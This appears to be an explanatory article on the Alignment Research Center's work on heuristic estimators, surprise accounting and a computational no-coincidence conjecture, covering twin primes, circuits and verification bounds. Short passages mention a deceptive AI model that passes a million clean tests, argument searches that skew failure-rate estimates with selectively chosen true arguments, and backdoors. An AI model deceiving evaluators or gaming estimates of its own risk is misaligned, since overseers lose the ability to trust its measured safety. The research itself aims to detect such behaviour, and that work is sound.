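Hilton went further in the Alignment Research Center's post on formal verification, concluding from the Max-of-K results that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior in question. These are usually harmless because they have no particular structure, but a lack of structure is very hard to prove.

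Hilton's examples include the digits of π. Nobody has proved that 0 makes up a tenth of them in the long run, although everyone expects it to. The usual argument is that nothing is known to favor any digit, so each should appear equally often. Hilton proposes to reason about networks in the same way, with heuristic arguments that assume there is no structure until someone points some out. These arguments give a best guess, which can change when new structure is found.

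The example of π overstates the difficulty in one respect. No finite count can settle a question about π's infinitely many digits, but a network that reads inputs of limited length has finitely many possible inputs. Any true claim about its accuracy therefore has a proof, though the proof may be too long. In the QK circuit, multiplying the four matrices was an easy way to show that the noise was harmless. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 10,000, the same product would take about 10¹⁴ operations, which is little compute. Nonlinear layers are harder because nobody can multiply out their effects in advance.

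Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and one trick doubled the bound for some of them. Their experiments show that these proofs have not scaled, but don't rule out shorter or tighter ones. The researchers call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether people can learn to understand large networks in enough detail.

Complexity theory gives a separate reason for doubt. A network can encode any logical formula, so proving that the network never outputs 1 may be the same as proving that no assignment of values makes the formula true. Most theorists believe that some formulas that can't be made true have no reasonably short proof of this. If so, no proof method works efficiently for every network, but ordinary training may never produce the networks that lack short proofs.

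A more practical problem is that safety requires tighter bounds. The cubic proof shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, when the true rate is 0.08%. That is a good result for Max-of-K, but it would be useless to a developer who needs to tell a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a thousand. A proof about an AI assistant would have to be far tighter, for a network that could be a hundred million times larger.

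ARC also produced a heuristic estimate for the same Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds do. That is encouraging but not surprising, since an estimate doesn't have to hold in the worst case. However, an estimate may be wrong if the search for structure has missed something important. The main advantage of a proof is that it would still give a true, though weaker, bound.

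## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

Mathematicians often make confident estimates of quantities about which they can prove very little. A standard example is the twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but number theorists have a good idea of how many lie below any given *N*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes this example from the mathematician Terence Tao and uses it to introduce the kind of reasoning ARC wants to apply to neural networks.

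### Counting twin primes

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number *x* up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of *x* + 2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, so the argument starts from the guess that the two events are unrelated, and multiplies:

P(*x* and *x* + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln *N* × 1/ln *N* = 1/ln² *N*.

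This gives about *N*/ln² *N* pairs. Someone who knows nothing about how two events are related has no more reason to expect a positive correlation than a negative one, so they guess that the events are independent. This guess is called the presumption of independence. For *N* = 1 million, the method predicts about 6,250 pairs if the density is adjusted to the size of each number. The true count is 8,169.

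The estimate is too low because small primes create a relation between *x* and *x* + 2. If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate. The prime 3 lowers it. If the two numbers were unrelated, the chance that 3 divides neither would be ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. In fact 3 divides neither only when *x* leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3, so the estimate falls by a factor of ¾. In general, each prime *p* above 2 multiplies it by

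(1 − 2/*p*) / (1 − 1/*p*)²,

which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Together the corrections raise the original estimate by about 32%. The prediction for one million becomes about 8,250, within 1% of the true count.

Each of these corrections replaces one assumption of independence with a weaker one, for example that the two events are independent once the remainders on division by 3 are known. The corrections do not refute the first argument, because the density of primes hasn't changed and multiplying the probabilities is still the best guess for someone who has noticed no relation between the events.

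Sometimes a correction overturns the answer. For pairs *x* and *x* + 1, the same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance in how the primes fall, assuming no further relation between them, but not for the possibility that someone would notice such a relation.

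The method has a mixed record on Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. For *n* = 4, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance of a solution, and successive corrections move it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. After checking a modest number of small cases, they are 99.99% confident that there is none. For *n* = 3, the method predicts a solution with probability 1. This is wrong because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so the absence of small solutions rules out large ones too. The method does better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has no solutions. It predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

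The same reasoning works outside number theory. Suppose 15 frictionless billiard balls start in the left half of a table, moving in random directions. Their positions and velocities make up 60 numbers, but if we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the four numbers that describe a single ball. After 20 seconds, each ball has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on the left. The calculation would take no more work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate.

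It does miss one rare case. If every ball starts out moving almost straight up and down the table, and no two are in line, they never collide and all stay on the left. The chance of this after *t* seconds is tiny, roughly proportional to 1/*t*¹⁵, but for large *t* this case accounts for most of the remaining bias toward the left. An error like this hardly affects an average, but it could matter a great deal when estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe.

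### What an estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof, and decides whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator *G* takes a formally specified quantity *Y* and a set of arguments *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ. It returns a number,

*G*(*Y* | *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ),

which is the best guess at *Y* in light of those arguments. To estimate how likely a statement is, let *Y* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so its guess is only as good as the arguments it receives. It has to accept several at once, because one argument may give a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it.

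*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digit is known, the natural guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

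The 2022 paper asks for six properties. In the table, every *G* receives the same arguments unless the row says otherwise.

| Property | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | *G*(*c*) = *c* for any number *c* written out in full | There is nothing to guess |
| Linearity | *G*(*aX* + *bY*) = *aG*(*X*) + *bG*(*Y*) | The estimate of a total should match the estimates of its parts |
| Respect for proofs | If *X* ≥ 0 has a proof, some argument based on it keeps *G*(*X*) ≥ 0 whatever other arguments *G* receives | Heuristic arguments should be able to do anything proofs can |
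| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on *X* leaves *G*(*X*) unchanged | Otherwise padding could move the estimate |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing | Repetition adds no information |
| Presumption of independence | *G*(*XY*) = *G*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) if no argument gives a reason to think *X* and *Y* are related | This is the default the theory is meant to capture |

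The properties exclude some estimators that sound reasonable. Suppose *G* always returns the midpoint of the tightest proven bounds. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so their sum is 1. But the midpoint rule gives each product an estimate of ½, for a total of 2, which violates linearity.

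The list does not require every new argument to improve the estimate, which no estimator could guarantee. In the digit example, the first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true value of 78, even though the proof was correct and *G* used it properly.

### Where the candidates fail

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the six have only informal definitions, because nobody has said exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

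The simplest candidate applies to Boolean circuits. It assumes that the inputs to every gate are independent and calculates, one gate at a time, the probability that each gate outputs 1. In the paper's small example, two gates share an input, so their outputs are strongly correlated. The method estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, or about 47%, when the true probability is 25%.

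The paper's best candidate, cumulant propagation, keeps track of selected correlations and sets the rest to zero. It has every property except respect for proofs. To see how it fails, take three quantities *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an argument has established that the covariance of *X* and *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has calculated the covariance of *X* and *Z*. Then the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is

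6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(*X*, *Z*) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(*X*, *Z*).

Setting the unknown covariance to zero makes the average of a square negative, which is impossible. Since *X* and *Z* both follow *Y* closely, they must be strongly correlated. A better guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. This guess comes from the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that adds the least structure beyond what the arguments have established.

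This repair is computationally feasible for covariances, but for relations among larger groups of quantities, the researchers knew of none that avoids an exponential slowdown. They also considered replacing every negative estimate with zero, but this would break linearity and discard the information behind the estimate. Cumulant propagation on Boolean circuits can likewise give probabilities below 0 or above 1.

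Neyman later studied an algorithm that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs on Boolean circuits. It lists all the constraints that these properties impose on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find numbers that satisfy them. But uninformative arguments can change its answer, so an estimator can have both properties and still not be sensible.

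A candidate estimator could also pass only because the expected answers were built into it. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private collection of intuitively convincing arguments and test any proposed estimator on them.

### How a heuristic argument differs from a proof

A valid proof is final, but some true statements may not have one. Imagine a function that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number, with no pattern or bias. It is almost certain that for every *N* above 100, more than 1% of its first *N* outputs are 1. The heuristic argument for this is the same as for the digits of π. A proof would have to use some special structure in the function, which has none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that most true statements are like this, and that mathematics looks different because mathematicians choose to work where there is structure.

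ARC's researchers expect every true statement to have a heuristic argument that makes it at least plausible, an idea close to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. Their evidence comes mostly from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave a remainder of 1. Number theorists eventually found an explanation, which depends on a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis that is unproven but has heuristic support. The researchers believe that most well-studied regularities now have this kind of explanation, and that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the open problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. These are their own informal judgments, and they warn that without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they cannot tell how often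 they would also accept bad ones. Their best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong axiom systems.

The definition of an estimator also covers Monte Carlo sampling, which ARC wants to exclude. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, and 1,000 of them, chosen at random, are calculated and all equal 7. A sampling estimator would estimate that nearly all the terms are 7. ARC wants "deductive" estimators, which would correct their estimates for those 1,000 terms and leave the rest unchanged. Sampling would almost certainly be far more accurate in this example, but it relies on the unseen terms resembling the seen ones and doesn't explain why the terms are 7.

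Nobody has defined "deductive" exactly. Banning randomness isn't enough, because running a network on a fixed list of random-looking inputs has the same limitation as random sampling. Logical induction, a method from agent foundations, also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but it gives weight to a kind of argument only after arguments of that kind have made good predictions.

### Steering the estimate with true arguments

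Someone who chooses which arguments *G* receives can skew its estimate using only correct ones. Nine of the 20 digits in the square-root example are above 4.5, and they add up to 60. If *G* receives proofs of only those nine, it still uses 4.5 for each of the other 11, and its estimate is 60 + 49.5 = 109.5. If it receives only the other 11 proofs, its estimate is 58.5. Both estimates are further from the true sum of 78 than the 90 that *G* estimates with no proofs.

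ARC expects an algorithm to search for arguments about a large network. If training rewarded that search for low estimates of the failure rate, it would tend to find whichever true arguments gave low estimates, even without any intent to deceive.

One answer in the 2022 paper is that when an estimate is intuitively well supported, there should be an argument that keeps *G* close to it whatever other arguments are added. The full set of 20 proofs does this for the digits. For the twin primes, any argument that moved the estimate far from the accepted formula would be a major discovery in number theory, so the researchers would expect it to be spurious. This requirement is a good test of an estimator, but it doesn't explain how to build one that passes.

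The paper also considers letting the other side reply. A statement counts as plausible if, for any set of arguments against it, someone could add further arguments that restore its probability to some level above zero. If one person showed *G* only the high digits, someone else could then show it the low ones. In some cases, however, the estimate never settles.

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether *G* itself should have to detect that arguments have been selected. If not, they want a measure of quality that gives one-sided arguments a low score. They suggest surprise accounting, which would penalize an argument for each computation it presents. A misleading argument could still distort *G*'s estimate, but the penalty would favor short explanations over long lists of convenient terms, so a search for arguments would be less likely to produce a misleading one.

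### Errors that nobody can predict

If an estimator can calculate that its own estimate is too low, it should already have given a higher one. The 2024 paper tries to turn this idea into a further property, by analogy with probability theory, where someone who expects tomorrow's forecast to put the chance of rain at 70% should put it at 70% now.

The first version is called iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set taken from it. Then

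*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′).

The inner term is the estimate that *G* would give after receiving all of Π. The equation requires that *G*'s prediction of that later estimate, given only Π′, equal its current estimate of *Y*. In the digit example, *G*'s estimate starts at 90. Its prediction of the estimate after the proof about √101 should also be 90, because that proof could move the estimate either way.

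Errors can balance out on average and still be predictable from something else. If a forecaster's rainfall estimates are too low whenever the temperature estimate is high, adding a multiple of the temperature estimate would improve them. A second property, error orthogonality, rules this out:

*G*((*Y* − *G*(*Y* | Π)) · *G*(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. The first factor is the error in estimating *Y*, and the second is an estimate of some other quantity *X*. The property says that *G* should expect no correlation between them.

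Both properties are hard to use because they concern *G*'s estimates of its own output. An estimator could satisfy the first by recognizing expressions of the form *G*(*Y* | Π) and returning *G*(*Y* | Π′), without improving its other estimates. The properties also give little help in designing *G*, because even the simplest equation that follows from them includes *G*'s code, which nobody has written yet.

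Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an alternative that they call accuracy. They choose a probability distribution *D* over many similar problems, and require the errors to be uncorrelated with some simple predictor *X*:

𝔼_*D*[(*Y* − *G*(*Y*)) · *X*] = 0.

When *X* is always 1, the condition means that the estimates are right on average. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, always satisfies the condition for those predictors, so it looked like a general way to merge arguments that give different estimates.

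The first test was to estimate the average product of *n* random variables that jointly follow a normal distribution. This average is a sum with one term for each way to split the variables into pairs. There are three such pairings for four variables and about 655 million for 20. An argument can provide an efficient way to add up a well-organized part of the sum. Merging two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. The paper proves that counting the shared pairings is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Estimating the count from random pairings often works, but becomes too slow when two arguments cover almost the same pairings.

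The second test was the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), the permanent is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who knows only that the entries average 2.25 would estimate 2 × 2.25² = 10.125. Someone who knows the row averages, 3 and 1.5, would estimate 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9, and the column averages also give 9. The row and column averages each change the first estimate by a factor of 8/9, so a natural way to combine them is to apply both factors. This gives 10.125 × 8/9 × 8/9 = 8, which is exact here because one row is a multiple of the other.

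Regression, however, can return a negative permanent for a matrix with no negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The natural merge avoids this but fails the accuracy condition, which suits additive corrections rather than multiplicative ones. The choice of *D* is also arbitrary. A developer with one trained network has no obvious collection of similar networks over which the estimator's errors should average out. The researchers gave up on the accuracy condition for these reasons. They still think a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they had no formal version of this principle that satisfied them.

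### Whether ARC still needs a general estimator

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the post announcing the 2022 paper, ARC described the open problem as central to its approach to ELK at the time. ARC did most of the work for the second paper in 2023 but did not publish it until October 2024. Neither paper produced a general estimator or an agreed rule for merging arguments.

In 2025 ARC took up the goal of outperforming random sampling, which made this less urgent. A method can beat sampling on one kind of network without having to evaluate arguments about primes or permanents. Its success is also easy to check by comparing its errors with those of sampling given the same compute. An algorithm that occasionally estimated a negative average for a squared quantity could still pass that test if its errors were small enough. One researcher described ARC's progress that year as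 the fastest since at least 2022.

The general problem may return with trained networks. The 2022 version of cumulant propagation needs advice about which correlations to track. For a trained network, much of that advice would concern structure that training created, and some process would have to find that structure.

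## Surprise accounting

An algorithm that searches for explanations of a network needs some way to score them. Hilton proposed one in June 2024, in the Alignment Research Center's post on formal verification, and called it surprise accounting. The score has two parts, both measured in bits, and a lower total is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

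An event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin has 1 bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row, with probability 1/1,024, has 10. The surprises of independent events add because their probabilities multiply.

A trained network's behavior is a fixed mathematical fact, so the probabilities here have to be heuristic, meaning best guesses given certain arguments. A later overview from the Alignment Research Center compares them to the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would accept. This gambler would put 50% on the trillionth digit of π being even, although the digit is already determined.

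The surprise of the explanation measures how much it relies on facts that happen to be true for no apparent reason. An explanation that relies on ten yes-or-no facts about a network, each of which could as easily have gone the other way, has 10 bits of surprise.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven two-input gates, in layers of four, two and one, and a final gate combines the two results. Any wire into a gate may have a NOT on it. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Someone with no explanation would treat each output as a fair coin flip, which carries one bit of surprise, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

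The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could as easily have been an AND, so this adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOTs also follow a pattern. On each of the eight wires where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT. On each of the seven later wires, either both halves have a NOT or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of wires. The two halves now tend to disagree, because their input wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the gates are random, Hilton estimates that each layer halves the correlation, which leaves −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%, and the total surprise barely changes.

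Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so no surprise is left.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left in the behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
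| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs saves less than 0.1 bits by itself, but the final explanation depends on it. A search could miss the best explanation if it discarded every fact that did not soon save more bits than it takes to state.

The example assumes that someone has checked every input, which is impossible for a large network, but the rule also works on a sample. After *n* outputs of TRUE, the OR-gate explanation has a total of 1 + 0.415*n* bits, while the full explanation's total stays at 23. At the 54th output, the full explanation has the lowest total of the four, and it implies that the other 202 outputs are also TRUE. Sampling alone suggests the same conclusion only if we assume that the unseen outputs resemble the seen ones.

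In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but that is not always true. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its outputs as random.

### Describing data and explaining behavior

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, an older principle that favors the statistical model with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. Hilton notes that surprise accounting also closely resembles the related Bayesian information criterion. In bits, this criterion is the surprise of the data under the fitted model plus about ½ log₂ *n* for each parameter fitted to *n* data points.

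Surprise accounting differs from minimum description length in what has to be explained. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, the best model under minimum description length is "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits to state and fits perfectly. But this model doesn't mention the circuit, so it cannot explain why these 15 gates produce those outputs. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and explains its outputs using facts about its parts. Likewise, "never does anything catastrophic" is a short and accurate description of a million clean test results, whether the AI model that produced them is harmless or deceptive.

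Surprise accounting can also be used to judge whether a lookup table is an explanation. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is the same as with no explanation. If the network gets the answers from a rule that takes 50 bits to state, that rule is a much better explanation. If the answers have no pattern and the network memorized them, Hilton considers the table good enough.

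Gross and colleagues measured the length of their compact proofs in arithmetic operations and their tightness in percentage points of accuracy, with no way to convert between the two. Surprise accounting measures both in bits, so every explanation has a single score that an algorithm can try to lower. However, bits don't measure computing time, so an explanation that is short to state could take far too long to use.

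### Where the bits come from

An explanation with low total surprise may still not be the best one. Hilton suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and the explanation is complete in that sense.

Optimization can be measured in bits because a search can produce coincidences. Someone who tries 1,024 random circuits and keeps the most unusual should expect a coincidence of about 10 bits. Hilton built his circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it to make the bottom half. A circuit of this shape has 15 gates with 30 input wires, which makes 45 two-way choices. He chose 21 at random and fixed the other 24, one more than the 23 bits the full explanation takes. The difference comes from the two wires into the final gate, where the explanation requires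 only that both have a NOT or both lack one.

The same count shows that the original 256 bits of surprise could not have been the lowest possible total. There are only 2⁴⁵ circuits of this shape, so even trying them all could account for a coincidence of only about 45 bits.

For a neural network, the corresponding limit is the size of its weights. An MLP with 328,000 weights, stored at 16 bits each, is about 5.2 million bits. If the smallest explanation of some behavior took 10 million bits, none of the possible networks of this size would be expected to show that behavior by chance, and training could not account for it by finding one that did. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that an object with much more independent structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence". ARC therefore expects an explanation no larger than the network to be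 enough. If none existed, the behavior would be a counterexample to the no-coincidence principle.

A copy of the weights satisfies this limit trivially. It is as large as the network and determines everything the network does, but the behavior still has to be calculated from it. A useful explanation also has to let an estimator reach the answer quickly.

Blind search could not supply millions of bits, since a billion billion tries yield only about 60. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is far more efficient because it calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. If 1,000 weights each affected the error separately, one step could move all of them the right way, which a random step would do only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. Over many steps with trillions of weights, training could plausibly supply enough bits to explain very elaborate structure. But weights in real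 networks interact, so it is hard to estimate how many bits a training run supplied, and the size of the network gives only an upper limit.

Even a close match between an explanation's surprise and the amount of optimization doesn't prove that the explanation is the best one. Hilton acknowledged that his construction might be accidentally redundant, and it is. De Morgan's laws let one swap an AND for an OR, without affecting the rest of the circuit, by adding or removing a NOT on both of the gate's inputs and on its output. The bottom half has seven gates, so 2⁷ = 128 versions of it give the same outputs. An explanation that says only that the bottom half is one of these has 16 bits of surprise instead of 23. The other 8 of the 24 bits of optimization went into details that don't affect the output. Training a real network serves many purposes at once, so the optimization behind any single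 behavior would be much harder to isolate.

Optimization can also produce a coincidence with no structure behind it. The Alignment Research Center considers a training method that tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An algorithm run during training could record this selection, but nobody could efficiently confirm the record from the finished network. Partly for this reason, Hilton expected to have to learn explanations in parallel with training, so that they could include information about how the model was optimized, including any backdoors.

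### What the rule leaves open

Every score depends on a reference distribution, which specifies how likely each feature of the circuit was beforehand. The final OR adds 1 bit of surprise because Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely. If 90% of random gates were ORs, it would add only 0.15 bits, but each pairing of an AND with an OR would add 2.5 bits instead of 1, and the full explanation would total about 32 bits. Hilton has acknowledged that his choice is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to defining surprise accounting formally. It is even less clear which networks a trained language model should be compared with.

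*steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post by a former ARC intern who had criticized the program, treats the choice of distribution as the explanation. On this view, you explain a circuit's behavior by treating the circuit as a random draw from a narrower class in which that behavior is less surprising. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 for every setting of its 20 binary inputs. If the output for each setting were a separate coin flip, the surprise would be about a million bits. If the output depends on only three of the inputs, there are only eight cases, and the surprise falls to 8 bits.

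Surprise accounting also requires a way to calculate the heuristic probabilities. Hilton calculated them by hand, with a rough argument for how the correlation shrinks. A general method would need the kind of heuristic estimator that ARC has not been able to build. The choice of estimator matters a great deal. For example, the starting figure of 256 bits treats the circuit's outputs as independent, but they all come from the same gates. About one in 20 random circuits of this shape always outputs TRUE. In some of these, one value of a single input is enough to make the top half TRUE, and the other is enough to make the bottom half TRUE.

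An event with a probability of one in 20 has a surprise of only 4.3 bits. If the estimator knew this frequency, the statement "this is one of the circuits that always output TRUE" would take 4.3 bits and leave no surprise. That total is lower than for any explanation in the table, even though the statement explains nothing. The rule therefore also needs to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by allowing only facts about individual gates and wires. Hilton's post does not give a general restriction.

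Two good explanations can also disagree about something that neither was chosen to explain. Suppose a model has produced no failures in a million runs. One explanation implies a failure rate of one in 10 million, and another, equally long, implies one in a trillion. The absence of failures has a surprise of 0.14 bits under the first and almost none under the second, so the two explanations score nearly the same even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 100,000. Hilton has suggested first finding an explanation of the model's general behavior, then refining it with an objective that concentrates on rare events.

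### Surprise accounting since 2025

In 2024 Hilton described a way to apply the rule. ARC would set up a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, perhaps a model of the network's internal activity, and use gradient descent to minimize its total surprise. It could then use the resulting explanation to estimate the failure rate. This would require an algorithm for calculating total surprise, which ARC has so far calculated in full only for simple examples.

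Since 2025 ARC has had a more practical test, which is whether an estimate beats random sampling. This test needs no reference distribution for explanations. ARC still uses surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understands a model, and it is trying to meet that standard on very small networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each.

The idea of counting the bits needed to describe structure is still present in ARC's work on how to convey structure to an estimator. According to ARC's 2026 overview, the current best guess is to use certain kinds of compression. For example, the 45 choices in Hilton's circuit normally take 45 bits to write down, but anyone who knows how he built it can reconstruct them all from the 21 random choices.

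The overview draws on two measures from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a class in which the object is typical. A random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because "it's random" covers everything important about the string.

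Neither measure limits how long the program may run. This matters for a system like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in its network, and they fit in a short program. But recovering the weights from that program means repeating the whole training run. The overview suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. ARC has not yet fully understood a nontrivial example of this kind.

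## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Surprise accounting can rank known explanations, but it gives no reason to think a good one exists. ARC expects one because of the no-coincidence principle, which Timothy Gowers proposed in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). Under this principle, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. ARC has since turned the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

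### Coincidences in number theory

One apparent coincidence is the number e^(π√163), which to 14 decimal places is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925.

Numbers built from e, π and square roots usually have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that any one of them falls this close to a whole number is around one in a trillion. Advanced number theory explains why e^(π√163) does, by giving a natural way to write it as a sum whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744 and whose other terms are all tiny.

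Gowers also uses the principle to explain why mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Mathematicians can't even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no bias has appeared. Mathematicians are confident that π is normal largely because nobody has any idea what a reason for a bias would look like.

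The evidence for the principle is mathematical experience. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger's essay *Opinion 90* describes it as a basic belief that most mathematicians take for granted and nobody can prove. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that the practice Gowers describes is puzzling, given what complexity theorists have shown about the difficulty of finding proofs. Gowers limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, but ARC needs a version that applies to arbitrary computations, because a network with billions of weights is not a natural mathematical object like π.

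### The conjecture

ARC formulated its version in 2023, and its researcher Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which no gate turns two different inputs into the same output. In a reversible circuit *C* on 3*n* bits, each of the 2³ⁿ possible strings is therefore the output for exactly one input.

Suppose an input ends in *n* zeros. If the output also ends in *n* zeros, call this a hit. The circuit has property *P* if there are no hits. According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm *V*, called the verifier, that meets three conditions:

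- *V* receives *C* and a string of bits called the advice, runs in polynomial time, and accepts or rejects.
- For every *C* with property *P*, there is some advice that makes *V* accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of *C*.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice only has to exist. Nobody needs to have an efficient way to find it.

ARC's suggested random circuit has *n*² layers of *n* gates, with random wiring between layers. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates that turn three bits into three bits. The choice of gates can matter. A commenter on the post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always turns a string of zeros into itself. Such a circuit can never have *P*, so a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture.

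### Why *P* needs a reason

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. Treating the inputs as roughly independent, the probability of no hits at all is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 20, more than a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should be hits. The probability that none is a hit is about 1 in 2^1,500,000. Choosing the gates and wires of a random circuit of this size takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^231,000 such circuits. Someone who examined them all shouldn't expect to find one that has *P* by luck. Surprise accounting makes this same comparison between the surprise of a behavior and the number of bits that went into choosing the circuit.

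The comparison works only when *n* is large. For *n* = 10, there are so many circuits that some should have *P* by chance, but a verifier could check circuits that small by running every relevant input.

Large circuits with *P* exist. A circuit that flips every bit turns *n* zeros at the end of the input into *n* ones, so it never has a hit. The calculation is wrong here because it models the circuit as a random shuffle, and an obvious fact about the gates shows that it isn't one. ARC's conjecture implies that whenever the calculation fails in this way, a short piece of advice can point out something unusual about the circuit.

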